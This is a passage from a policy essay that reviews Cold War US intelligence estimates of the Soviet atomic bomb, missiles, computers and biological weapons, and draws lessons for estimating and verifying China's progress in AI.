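Fist and colleagues recommend both more spying on Chinese AI and talks with China about managing its risks. The two can support each other because, they argue, countries often need a way to check compliance before they will sign an agreement, and secret intelligence can provide one. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union even promised not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means each used to verify the other's compliance.

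Hacking into a Chinese laboratory's network is more provocative than photographing the building from above. If China found American spyware there, it might move research to better-hidden sites or refuse inspections. Its reaction might also be milder, since Chinese intelligence is trying to break into American laboratories too and presumably expects the same in return. The public evidence doesn't show how much damage such a discovery would do.

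The greatest risk is probably to inspection equipment. Inspectors might one day put meters inside Chinese data centres to tell whether the chips are training models or serving customers. China would have to trust that the meters sent out no other information, and it has reason to worry because American intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Fist and colleagues concede that foreign governments may trust equipment less if the American government helped develop it, but they think speed matters more.

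CAISI's two roles in these plans make the problem worse. The Action Plan has it help gather and share intelligence on foreign AI, while Fist and colleagues want it to lead the development of inspection technology with industry. A Chinese official would have good reason to refuse inspection equipment designed by an office that also works with US intelligence agencies. The US government could reduce this suspicion by giving the inspection work to a separate body and letting Chinese engineers take the equipment apart before anyone installs it.

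## The Soviet atomic bomb and the missile estimates

Most proposals for monitoring Chinese AI assume that American agencies can judge a secretive rival's technology from outside. Many of these agencies' Cold War estimates are now public, so anyone can compare them with what the Soviet Union was doing. In late August 1949, the CIA thought the first Soviet atomic bomb was most likely four years away, but the Soviet Union tested one five days later. In early 1960, the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have at least 140 launchers for long-range missiles by mid-1961, but it had four by then.

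### Why the CIA expected the bomb in 1953

In October 1946, analysts at the CIA's immediate predecessor estimated that the Soviet Union would build its first bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows how further work made this estimate more precise but less accurate. In July 1948, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent President Truman an *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable one. The agency repeated the 1953 date on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August.

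The analysts relied mainly on what they knew about uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore containing only 1–2% uranium. America and Britain bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment for processing uranium. But the analysts knew about Soviet reserves only from pre-war geological surveys, which had missed deposits in the Urals that the Soviet Union was mining by 1946.

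The analysts also assumed that the export controls were working, and a March 1948 report concluded on this basis that Soviet atomic plants were short of equipment. Analysts could easily repeat this circular reasoning with Chinese AI. If they assume that chip controls work, they will find that China is short of chips, and Congress may then take the shortage as proof that the controls work.

The CIA had better evidence. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the works was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside a nuclear programme, and shipping papers showed three rail cars of it leaving for a uranium plant near Moscow. The monthly shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts saw that this didn't fit their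 figure for Soviet ore, but they trusted the ore figure over the calcium evidence.

A scientist who worked at the CIA at the time later blamed hubris. Steury suggests that the analysts, who mostly had scientific backgrounds, were also unused to relying on reports from spies. The subject got little attention, since none of the CIA's roughly 80 estimates from 1946 to 1949 dealt solely with the Soviet bomb.

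Another mistake was to use the American project as a timetable for the Soviet one. Soviet scientists knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they started. They could read an official American report on how the bomb was built, and they had spies inside the American project. Burr (2009) writes that spying saved them a year or two.

Congress was receiving regular reports throughout this period. According to a State Department (1949) note that accompanied the July 1949 edition, the chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had asked for an estimate every six months, and the estimates were meant to err on the side of safety by assuming that the Soviet Union would solve its remaining problems fairly quickly. The note also shows how missing evidence can mislead. A reactor that makes plutonium needs heavy water or very pure graphite to slow its neutrons. The analysts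 had proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme but not even rumours of suitable graphite. They calculated that a programme using only heavy water could not produce a bomb before mid-1951. They did not rule out graphite, and the plutonium in the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor.

### How a weather plane found the test

The United States learned of the test quickly because the Air Force had prepared to detect one. In September 1947 General Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, had ordered its air arm to find a way to detect atomic explosions anywhere in the world.

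A nuclear explosion in the open air scatters radioactive particles, which the wind can carry for thousands of miles. To catch these particles, weather planes carried filter papers on regular flights across the path of air coming from the Soviet Union. After each flight, technicians measured the papers' radioactivity and raised an alert if it passed a threshold. The first 111 alerts all had natural causes, such as earthquakes.

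Alert 112 came on 3 September 1949, five days after the test. Northrup and Rock, in a history written for the CIA's classified journal, describe a filter paper that had spent three hours at 18,000 feet between Japan and Alaska. It gave 85 counts a minute, above the threshold of 50, and a second paper from the same plane gave 153. Over the next two weeks the Air Force flew 92 special missions and collected more than 500 radioactive samples.

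Chemists could work out when the explosion had happened because it produces many radioactive substances, which decay at different known rates. The proportions therefore change with time:

Age of debris = ln(starting ratio ÷ measured ratio) ÷ difference between the two decay rates

For example, half of any amount of barium-140 decays in about 13 days, while ruthenium-106 takes about a year. If the ratio of barium to ruthenium has fallen to half its starting value, the explosion happened about two weeks ago. Meteorologists traced the air backwards and reached a similar date, between 27 and 29 August. The debris also showed that the bomb used plutonium. Analysts later found weak traces of the blast in old sound recordings and located it to within 100 miles.

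The programme almost lost its funding during these weeks. A military research board had long thought it too expensive. By 16 September, when laboratories were already analysing the samples, the board had ordered a halt to further spending. Officials had to get the order reversed.

A signature such as fallout can confirm an event that analysts failed to predict, but it gives no advance warning. Detecting it also requires knowing what to look for and funding the search through false alarms, of which there were 111 in the Soviet case. AI has no equally good signature, because training a model releases nothing into the air and a data centre's heat shows only that its chips are running.

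Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. Three days earlier, a CIA paper still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

At a secret hearing on 17 October, Hillenkoetter told the joint committee that the CIA had been wrong by only "a few months". That was true of the estimate's earliest possible date, mid-1950. The committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, then read out the most probable date, mid-1953. The estimate gave no probability for either, so Hillenkoetter could choose the more flattering one afterwards. If the analysts had put the chance of a test before 1950 at, say, 2% or 20%, the committee could have judged them more fairly.

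### Five hundred bombers become five hundred missiles

The agencies' next big error was to overestimate the Soviet bomber force. In July 1955 American attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 of the new Bison heavy bombers, and the Air Force assumed that about twice as many existed. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* concludes that the same ten planes had probably flown past several times in different formations.

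*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of how Air Force analysts then forecast the size of the Soviet bomber fleet. They estimated the size of the Bison factory, assumed that it ran efficiently with two shifts, and added a second factory that they expected the Soviet Union to build. They concluded that the Soviet Union would have about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. This was roughly the number they thought it would need to attack America.

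CIA economists checked this by studying the numbers on the planes' tails. They found numbers ending in 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 25 to 29. The factory was apparently building planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, so the forecast was about twice as high as it should have been.

In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. In October, a similar rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The agencies dropped their forecast of a large bomber force, but in November they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. According to Kaplan, the Air Force kept the number and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs".

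The agencies also expected the first missiles sooner. CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957) moved the expected date for the first ten from 1960–61 to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country had begun mass-producing ICBMs, and the CIA accepted this as fact in a paper that June, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975).

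Tests were the best evidence that the programme was slower. A panel of outside engineers and officers had expected the Soviet Union to have fired 30 to 40 ICBMs by July 1959, but the total was 25 when the panel met in August. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace, and the agencies stopped believing that it was a crash programme. But they still assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy large numbers of the missile it was testing.

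### Senators, generals and 36 footnotes

In January 1960 Senator Lyndon Johnson, who wanted to be president, demanded that the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, explain why the "yardstick" had changed in the new estimate of Soviet missiles. A year earlier the Secretary of Defense had testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. The new secretary now said there was no gap, because the agencies were estimating what the Soviet Union intended to build rather than what it could build.

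The question was fair, because switching from "could" to "will" lowers a forecast even if nothing has changed in the other country. Dulles replied that the CIA also had more evidence. The senators were sceptical. Three leading critics of President Eisenhower's defence policy (Johnson, Stuart Symington and John F. Kennedy) sought the Democratic nomination that year. Kennedy won it, and then the presidency, after campaigning partly on the missile gap.

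The hearing did improve the analysis. Only five or six people in the responsible CIA office had been working full-time on where the Soviet Union was deploying missiles of any kind. Dulles was angry and set up a task force of about 30 people.

The Air Force had not shared its own list of suspected launch sites. When a joint committee of the agencies demanded the evidence and reviewed about 95 places, it could confirm only the known test range. It classed four more as possible and none as probable. Roland Inlow, the task force's deputy head, had calculated that a programme as large as the forecasts implied would need up to 500,000 construction workers, whom American intelligence would probably have noticed.

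The Air Force replied that the agencies were missing the sites because they were looking in the wrong places. Nobody could refute this, because American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 whose planned route would have covered two of the most important suspected sites, and the flights stopped.

The August 1960 estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes. For mid-1963, the Air Force expected 700 ICBMs, Dulles preferred a figure of 400, and the Army and Navy expected 200. The true number of launchers was 91.

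### What the satellites saw

The first successful Corona spy satellite flew that same month. Bird and Bird report that it brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Its successors gradually showed that most of the suspected sites were not missile bases.

In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for Britain and the United States, said that Khrushchev's great missile force was practically non-existent. The agencies also learned from tests that the Soviet Union was developing smaller missiles. The first Soviet ICBM was a good space rocket but a poor weapon, because it needed supercooled fuel that it could not hold for long. The analysts had interpreted the tests of this missile correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion about how many the Soviet Union would deploy.

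In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of the current force to 10–25 launchers. According to the text reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the most likely deployment areas. Other sites could still have existed, but the Soviet Union could have had hundreds of launchers only if nearly all of them were in the areas that the satellites had missed.

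| Date | Most agencies, February 1960 | Air Force, February 1960 | Main estimate, June 1961 | Main estimate, September 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 10–25 (for September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

The September estimate was still too high for 1961, but its forecast for mid-1963 was right. The Air Force dissented even then, estimating the mid-1961 force at about 50.

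The United States had been ahead since at least 1961, and probably since 1959. By then it had started or sped up about a dozen weapons programmes in response to the Soviet launches of 1957.

### Congress orders second opinions

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) of November 1995 concluded that no country beyond the established nuclear powers would acquire, within 15 years, a missile able to threaten the contiguous 48 states or Canada. Many members of Congress thought the estimate understated the threat. Some officials in the Clinton administration used it as a reason to delay a national missile defence. The chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recalled at a hearing in December 1996 that critics had suspected politics had shaped the estimate.

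Congress obtained three outside reviews. Its own auditor, the GAO, spent six months on the first at the request of a House committee chairman. *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996) found that the estimate had stated its main judgment with 100% certainty while acknowledging gaps in the intelligence.

Congress then passed a law requiring a review by experts from outside the government. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, chaired the panel and presented its results to the Senate (Gates, 1996, *Intelligence Analysis on the Long-Range Missile Threat to the United States*). The panel agreed that a threat of this kind was unlikely before 2010 and rejected the charge of political influence, according to Cerniello's *Panel Upholds NIE Assessment of Ballistic Missile Threat to U.S.*

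Congress also created a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary. On 15 July 1998 it reported unanimously that states such as North Korea could have an ICBM ready for use roughly five years after deciding to build one, according to PBS. The United States might get no warning, because it might not know when a country had decided to build one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies* summarises the commission's reasoning that these countries could import technology from Russia and China and skip the long series of tests that American engineers considered normal.

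Six weeks later, on 31 August, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. The rocket failed to put a satellite into orbit, but American analysts had not expected the third stage, and the launch made the commission's forecast look right. The next year Congress made it national policy to deploy a missile defence as soon as the technology allowed.

The 1995 estimate nevertheless turned out to be right. North Korea's larger rockets failed in 2006 and 2009, and it first tested an ICBM in July 2017, almost seven years after the 15-year period ended. The auditors' criticism was still sound, because the agencies had no basis for complete certainty. The estimate also left out Alaska and Hawaii, which are closer to North Korea. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat* praised the commission for covering all 50 states and for considering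 missiles launched from ships or from other countries' territory.

The commission's forecast is harder to judge because its five-year period begins with a decision that outsiders can't see. A reader in 1998 might have expected a North Korean ICBM by about 2003, 14 years too early. But a defender can always say that North Korea decided later, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong. The commission was right, though, that a country could manage with few tests. In 2017 North Korea took less than five months to get from its first ICBM test to a missile that could probably reach the whole United States.

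After the commission's report, the agencies paid more attention to what countries could do, while still judging what they would probably do. In 2001 they estimated that the United States would most likely face ICBM threats from both North Korea and Iran before 2015. Neither country had tested an ICBM by 2015, so the change in approach made the forecast less accurate.

Congress's reviews were useful because they exposed overconfidence and made the agencies consider other ways a country could obtain a missile. They did not settle which forecast was right. Opponents of missile defence had quoted the estimate, and supporters could now quote the commission.

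### What pushes an estimate up or down

When evidence is thin, estimates depend mostly on assumptions. Analysts tend to interpret missing evidence according to what they already believe, so it can raise or lower an estimate. In 1949 the absence of rumours about graphite made a Soviet bomb seem further away. In 1960 the Air Force took the absence of launch sites as a sign that the Soviet Union was hiding them.

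Estimates also depend on what a rival publicizes or hides. American analysts thought the Soviet bomb project was behind when Stalin kept it secret, and later thought the Soviets were ahead in missiles when Khrushchev boasted about them. A Chinese AI company has reasons both to advertise high test scores to attract customers and to keep quiet about smuggled chips or an unreleased model.

The armed services also had interests at stake. A large Soviet missile force would have justified a larger American one, which the Air Force would have run. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, had the lowest estimates, though even these were too high. Bird and Bird describe the services' positions as sincere convictions, but interests can influence a sincere estimate by making one assumption about factory shifts seem more natural than another. The footnotes at least let readers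 see which service held which view. A single agreed figure would have hidden this.

Fear of blame may also affect estimates. The CIA's estimating office was abolished in 1950, partly because it had missed the Soviet bomb. An analyst who remembered that in 1957 would have had good reason to prefer a forecast that was too high to one that was too low, though this is hard to prove from the documents.

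### Is the AI race another missile gap?

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". The comparison may fit in a way he didn't intend, because Sputnik was a real achievement, but many Americans wrongly concluded from it that the Soviet Union was winning the missile race.

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on global risks, had warned against this kind of mistake in his 2022 essay *Are You Really in a Race?* Leo Szilard urged the United States to build an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany did, but by the middle of the war Germany had no serious prospect of one. Daniel Ellsberg worked on American nuclear plans while he believed in the missile gap, but the Soviet Union had only four ICBM launchers. Both men helped speed up an arms race against a rival that was barely competing. Belfield argues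 that people who worry about AI should check much more carefully before deciding they have to outpace China.

The warning applies best where the evidence is still as poor as it was in 1960, such as on secret training runs and the output of Chinese chip factories. Each official figure for Huawei's production, for example, suited the policy at the time. The interests involved are also more mixed than they were during the missile gap. An AI developer that opposes new safety rules benefits if Congress thinks China is close behind. So does a chip company that wants to sell to China, since it can argue that export controls have failed.

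The comparison is weaker for published models, because anyone can download and test many of China's best ones, while nobody in Washington could examine a Soviet missile. The dispute also differs from the one in 1960, when many Americans thought they were behind when they were ahead. Most current estimates put the United States ahead in AI but differ on whether the lead is three months or eight.

Those who fear complacency can point to 1949 and to the years after the missile gap. In March 1963 the agencies saw no evidence that the Soviet Union was trying even to match the number of American intercontinental weapons (State Department, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63*, 1963). By October 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,500 ICBM launchers, compared with 1,054 in the United States. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist whose work had contributed to the alarm of the 1950s, argued in 1974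 that American forecasts in the previous decade had usually been too low. However, the agencies may have been right about Soviet plans in 1963, and Soviet leaders may have expanded those plans later, partly because the United States had built so many missiles.

Underestimates can also lead to overreaction. The surprise of the 1949 test was one reason officials called for a huge increase in military spending in NSC 68, a secret report of April 1950. Soon after the test, Air Force analysts had estimated that Soviet bombers could deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States and return home. Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs even at the end of 1951.

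## The Soviet lag in computers

Computers are a closer precedent for AI than missiles are. They were a commercial product with military uses, the United States and its allies restricted exports to preserve their lead over the Soviet Union, and American intelligence had to estimate that lead in years. In 1985 the CIA estimated it at three to more than ten years, depending on the component. The agency also expected the gap to widen, and the little evidence available since 1991 suggests that it did.

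### How to measure a lag in years

CIA's secret assessment *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared the dates when customers first received equivalent American and Soviet products, much as CAISI compares the release dates of AI models. This worked well because so many Soviet computers were copies. Engineers modelled the Ryad series of mainframes (large computers that served many users) on two generations of IBM machines. The SM-4, a smaller computer, could run software written for the American PDP-11 without changes. Even so, the measured lag depended on which American model the analysts chose. The SM-4 came four years after the PDP-11/34A, which it copied, but five years after the PDP-11/40, which its first version may have copied.

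The analysts had little Soviet hardware to examine. They relied on catalogues, technical articles, export brochures, émigrés and trade fairs, where one computer on display did not run and another was a scale model. In 1978 an American company received a Soviet microprocessor, the chip that does a small computer's calculations, and its design showed that Soviet engineers could produce original work as well as copies. But nobody had tested the newer Ryad mainframes against their published specifications, which the CIA thought were too optimistic.

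| Technology | Soviet lag, CIA estimate of March 1985 |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers, such as the SM-4 | 4–6 years |
| Large software systems | 5–10 years |
| Mainframes | 7–8 years |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 years |
| Magnetic tape drives | 18 years |

A first delivery shows that a country can make a product, but not in what quantity or how well it works. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The agency thought that accounting for quantity and quality would add about four years to the Soviet lag in mainframes.

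### A committee on technology transfer

Congress helped get the intelligence agencies more involved. In 1981 the Senate Intelligence Committee asked William Casey, the CIA's director, what the agencies were doing to stop the loss of Western technology, how much the Soviet Union had gained from it, and what would improve their work. Casey's reply that October, CIA's *Summary Report on Technology Transfer to Communist Countries* (1981), admits that the agencies had played only a marginal role in export controls. The one specific task the law gave them there was to help the Commerce Department find out whether foreign companies also sold a controlled American product. They had not yet been able to assess what many known acquisitions meant for Soviet industry and weapons.

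John McMahon, the CIA's head of analysis, had already set up a technology transfer centre inside the agency, with a planned staff of about 20. His September memo, *Technology Transfer Organizations* (McMahon, 1981), also proposed a committee to coordinate all the agencies, which Casey approved as the Technology Transfer Intelligence Committee. It guided how information was collected, assessed what the Soviet Union gained from legal and illegal transfers, and advised other departments on exports and foreign visitors. According to the CIA's *Technology Transfer Intelligence Committee (TTIC)* (1982), it met monthly and had one subcommittee for exchange visits and another for export licences and suspected smuggling. The committee's staff came from the CIA, the FBI and the Customs Service.

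*Finding Common Ground* (1991), a National Academies study of export controls by a panel of outside experts, explains that the committee had no power to make policy and instead supplied intelligence for other officials' decisions. The committee would be a good model for a joint mission on Chinese AI because it brought licensing officials and intelligence analysts together. But it mainly studied what the Soviet Union took from the West. The CIA's science and weapons analysts separately estimated how far behind Soviet computers were.

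### What Farewell added

The best information on Soviet needs came from Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated the technology that Soviet spies had collected. He volunteered to help French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell, and he supplied it with 4,000 KGB documents. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981.

Gus Weiss, who worked on the National Security Council staff, writes in *The Farewell Dossier* that he had long suspected an organised Soviet campaign to collect technology, but intelligence officials had told him there was no evidence of one. The documents named more than 200 KGB officers who collected technology, gave over 100 leads to their sources, and listed what Soviet industry still wanted. Such a list is excellent evidence for measuring a lag because it shows what the rival's own engineers think they cannot make.

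Weiss also says that the CIA used the list to plant faulty computer chips and other defective goods on Soviet buyers. The story may be true, but Weiss had proposed the operation himself and had reason to emphasize its success.

### Two public reports

The CIA published its first detailed account of the Soviet campaign in April 1982. The reprint in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) describes how the Soviet Union had bought enough Western equipment, legally and illegally, to build a military chip industry quickly. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) updated this account with far more detail from Vetrov's documents. The Soviet Union had executed him in 1983, so publication could no longer endanger him.

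Soviet officials estimated that Western equipment and documents helped more than 5,000 military research projects a year in the early 1980s. They also estimated that papers on the radar of the American F-18 fighter alone saved about five years of work. These figures came from Soviet ministries, which makes them more credible than an outside guess, but the ministries had reasons to exaggerate. The Pentagon acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings but considered the totals conservative. Six years later, the National Academies panel found that the agencies still had difficulty telling how much Western technology had improved Soviet weapons.

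Most important for Congress, the Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that the Soviet Union had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, and that this was largely why the West's lead in microelectronics had fallen from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years.

The secret CIA assessment from six months earlier also put Soviet microprocessors four to six years behind. But it described Soviet progress as "overwhelmed" by faster progress in the West and Japan, and forecast that the American lead would grow by one to three years by 1986. Both accounts could be right, because one covered the previous ten years and the other was a forecast. But a senator who read only the public report would have concluded that the Soviet Union was catching up. That impression also suited the administration, which wanted stricter export controls.

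### From intelligence to control lists

The United States coordinated its controls with allies through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Governments set it up by informal agreement in 1949, and by the 1980s its 15 members were Japan and most of the NATO countries. They kept a common list of goods and data that companies could not freely sell to communist states.

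In 1974 Weiss led a study of computer exports for President Nixon. It predicted that the Soviet Union would spend its scarce foreign currency on the most powerful computers it could get. These computers were also the most useful for designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes. Nixon therefore let companies sell somewhat more powerful machines than before, but banned sales of the largest and restricted the technology for making them.

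Intelligence had more influence on the lists after 1981. According to the CIA's *Report of the SIG on the Transfer of Strategic Technology* (1983), officials said the agencies' support was key to progress in a review of the CoCom list. By 1985 the allies had added selected items to the list, and several countries had strengthened enforcement.

The Soviet Union kept finding ways around the controls. The Office of the Secretary of Defense counted more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that diverted goods to it. In late 1983, Richard Mueller, a West German dealer who at one time had more than 75 companies, tried to send the Soviet Union seven large American computers through front companies in South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment.

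The National Academies panel criticised officials for "mirror image" assumptions, meaning that they judged Soviet needs by those of Western forces. Soviet missiles show how misleading this could be. Soviet chips were unreliable, so engineers put three computers in each long-range missile where the Americans used one. Individual computers failed in flight tests, but the CIA knew of no test that had failed because of the onboard computer system as a whole. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says* reported that by 1988 the Pentagon thought the Soviet Union was closing the gap in weapons even though America kept a sizable lead in data processing.

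CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994. Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, each country decides for itself how to apply the common list, as a US House of Representatives committee later noted. The US government now has to persuade individual governments to match its limits on chip sales to China.

### How well the estimates held up

Other official estimates from the 1980s were similar. A 1983 National Intelligence Estimate, excerpted in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put Soviet technology for future weapons about five years behind the West, but up to 15 years behind in some areas of computing. In November 1985 the CIA cited a lag of four to ten years in computer hardware.

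There have been few independent checks since the Soviet Union collapsed. Weiss cites one from 1994 by Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's former science adviser, who put the Soviet lag in computers and microelectronics at 15 years. Some people in Moscow were more pessimistic. In *The Crisis in Soviet Computer Science*, Janouch retells a local joke in which Japanese experts first judge Soviet electronics to be 15 or 20 years behind, then decide they will never catch up.

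Sagdeev's figure suggests that the CIA was right about the direction of the gap but underestimated its size. A lag cannot grow by more than one year per year, and it grows that fast only if the country behind stops improving. If Soviet microprocessors were four to six years behind at the end of 1984, they could have been at most 11 to 13 years behind when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. The CIA's extra years for quantity and quality could explain the difference from Sagdeev's 15 years. So could rounding, since his figure was one man's summary of a whole industry.

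The CIA also expected the Soviet Union to build its first supercomputer within about three years. Sagdeev thought the lack of a Soviet-made supercomputer was the most striking sign of backwardness. They may have had different machines in mind, because the CIA was willing to call the planned Elbrus-2 a supercomputer, though it would perform just over 100 million operations per second. Forecasts of a "supercomputer" or "artificial general intelligence" are hard to score unless someone defines the term first.

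### Would the Soviet Union have lagged anyway?

Weiss attributed much of the lag to the export controls. Spies had not obtained the design of a supercomputer, Soviet engineers could not build one, and the 1974 rules prevented the Soviet Union from buying one. The Pentagon's figures on chipmaking equipment also suggest that the controls mattered, since the gap had narrowed when the Soviet Union evaded them.

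Most of the causes the CIA listed were features of the Soviet system. Factory managers had to meet production quotas and gained little by taking risks on new products. Secrecy kept engineers from learning what others had already done, so they duplicated work. Some institutes designed computers that the factories could not build. Officials also worried that computers would weaken their control over information.

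A Japanese company sold the Soviet Union a complete factory for plated-wire memory, an early way of storing data, and handed it over in December 1976. The factory could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but it produced fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, less than 5% of its capacity. The equipment was sound, and the CIA reported that the problem was poor Soviet metal. The Japanese company stopped making this kind of memory in 1976, so even a perfect factory would have given the Soviet Union an outdated product.

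Copying also caused delays. The CIA estimated that a team would need one to four years to take apart and reproduce an American microprocessor, and American companies used that time to design the next one.

The Soviet system probably explains most of the lag, but export controls lengthened it where the Soviet Union lacked a particular machine. In 1983 and 1984, the Soviet Union illegally bought several precision milling machines from the Japanese company Toshiba. The machines barely reduced its general backwardness, but they allowed it to make quieter propellers, which made its submarines much harder to track.

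Few of the CIA's explanations for Soviet weakness apply to Chinese AI companies, which compete for customers, publish much of their research and can replace a failed product in months. The Soviet history therefore gives little reason to think that China would lag in AI without controls.

### What analysts can do now that they could not do then

The Soviet Union sold few computers abroad, so the CIA often had to judge a machine from its brochure. Government testers can now download many of China's best AI models and measure them directly. But choosing what to compare a model with is harder for them than it was for the CIA, because Chinese models, unlike the SM-4, usually have no single American original.

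Timing also matters much more for AI. The CIA's 1985 assessment used information available up to 1 November 1984 and came out the following March. That delay of about four months hardly mattered when the Soviet lag was estimated in years, but it is longer than the shortest current estimate of China's lag in AI.

An AI model is also easier to copy than a chip. The CIA warned in 1985 that even a novice could duplicate a stolen program, and the same is true of a model's weights. After such a theft, American analysts might keep reporting a lag of several months when the lag had already disappeared.

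Downloading and testing a Chinese company's public model does not show Congress what the Chinese army is using. The CIA had much the same problem with Soviet computers. It based its assessment on civilian computers and assumed that military ones were similar. It had reliable reports of Soviet military interest in microprocessors, but could not identify a single weapon that contained one.

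## Soviet biological weapons and Iraq's aluminium tubes

American intelligence had even less evidence about Soviet biological weapons than about Soviet computers. A plant that grows anthrax for weapons can use the same tanks as a vaccine plant, and unlike a nuclear test, it sends no fallout across borders. American agencies suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but they greatly underestimated it until a Soviet scientist defected in 1989. In 2002 they made the opposite mistake about Iraq, when most of them concluded that it was buying aluminium tubes for a nuclear weapons programme. The tubes were almost certainly for rockets.

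### Weapons research in a civilian organisation

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty banning such weapons, in 1972. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for making vaccines and other medicines. Biopreparat did make medicines, but generals ran it, and its main purpose was to turn diseases such as plague, anthrax and smallpox into weapons. The cover let its institutes buy foreign equipment and recruit young biologists, many of whom thought they were working on vaccines or on defences against an enemy's weapons.

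At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, Biopreparat hid an anthrax factory inside a complex that made pesticides and other civilian products. By later estimates, the factory could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in ten months. But it would have started full production only if war was approaching, so in peacetime there was little output to detect.

Satellites could photograph the fences, bunkers and ventilation stacks at such sites. But a vaccine plant that handles dangerous microbes also needs guards, cold storage and filtered air, and a photograph can't show what is growing inside a tank. Analysts could use the images to decide where to look, but not to establish what a building was for.

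### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax near a military laboratory called Compound 19. Rumours reached the West within months, and in March 1980 the United States publicly asked for an explanation. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals.

Contaminated meat would infect the gut, while a leak from a weapons laboratory would infect the lungs. American intelligence had reports of lung disease and of soldiers taking part in the clean-up. Sceptics pointed out that anthrax was common among livestock in the region, and that people kept falling ill for about six weeks, when a single cloud of spores should have made everyone sick within days. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the CIA on the case, found the Soviet account plausible for years.

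Another accusation made the American case harder to believe. In 1981 the United States said that Soviet allies were spraying a toxic "yellow rain" on villages in South-East Asia. Meselson and others argued that the yellow spots were bee droppings, and many scientists came to agree.

Better evidence on Sverdlovsk came only as the Soviet Union collapsed. Two local pathologists had secretly kept tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then took a team to the city to find out where the victims had been. The team identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died (Meselson and colleagues, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994). Most of the patients had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from Compound 19, and animals had died along the same line up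 to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April.

The study also found that some people had fallen ill as late as 43 days after the leak, which answered the sceptics' best argument. The whole outbreak may have come from less than a gram of spores. It took 13 years to settle what had happened, mainly because outside investigators could not visit the hospitals and homes where the evidence was.

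### A defector who told the truth and one who didn't

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, contacted the British embassy on a trip to Paris in October 1989. He told British intelligence that Biopreparat was a weapons organisation with many institutes, and that its projects included developing antibiotic-resistant plague bacteria. The United States had been accusing the Soviet Union of violating the treaty since 1984, but its analysts had concentrated on a few military sites and had not understood that a supposedly civilian network was doing much of the work.

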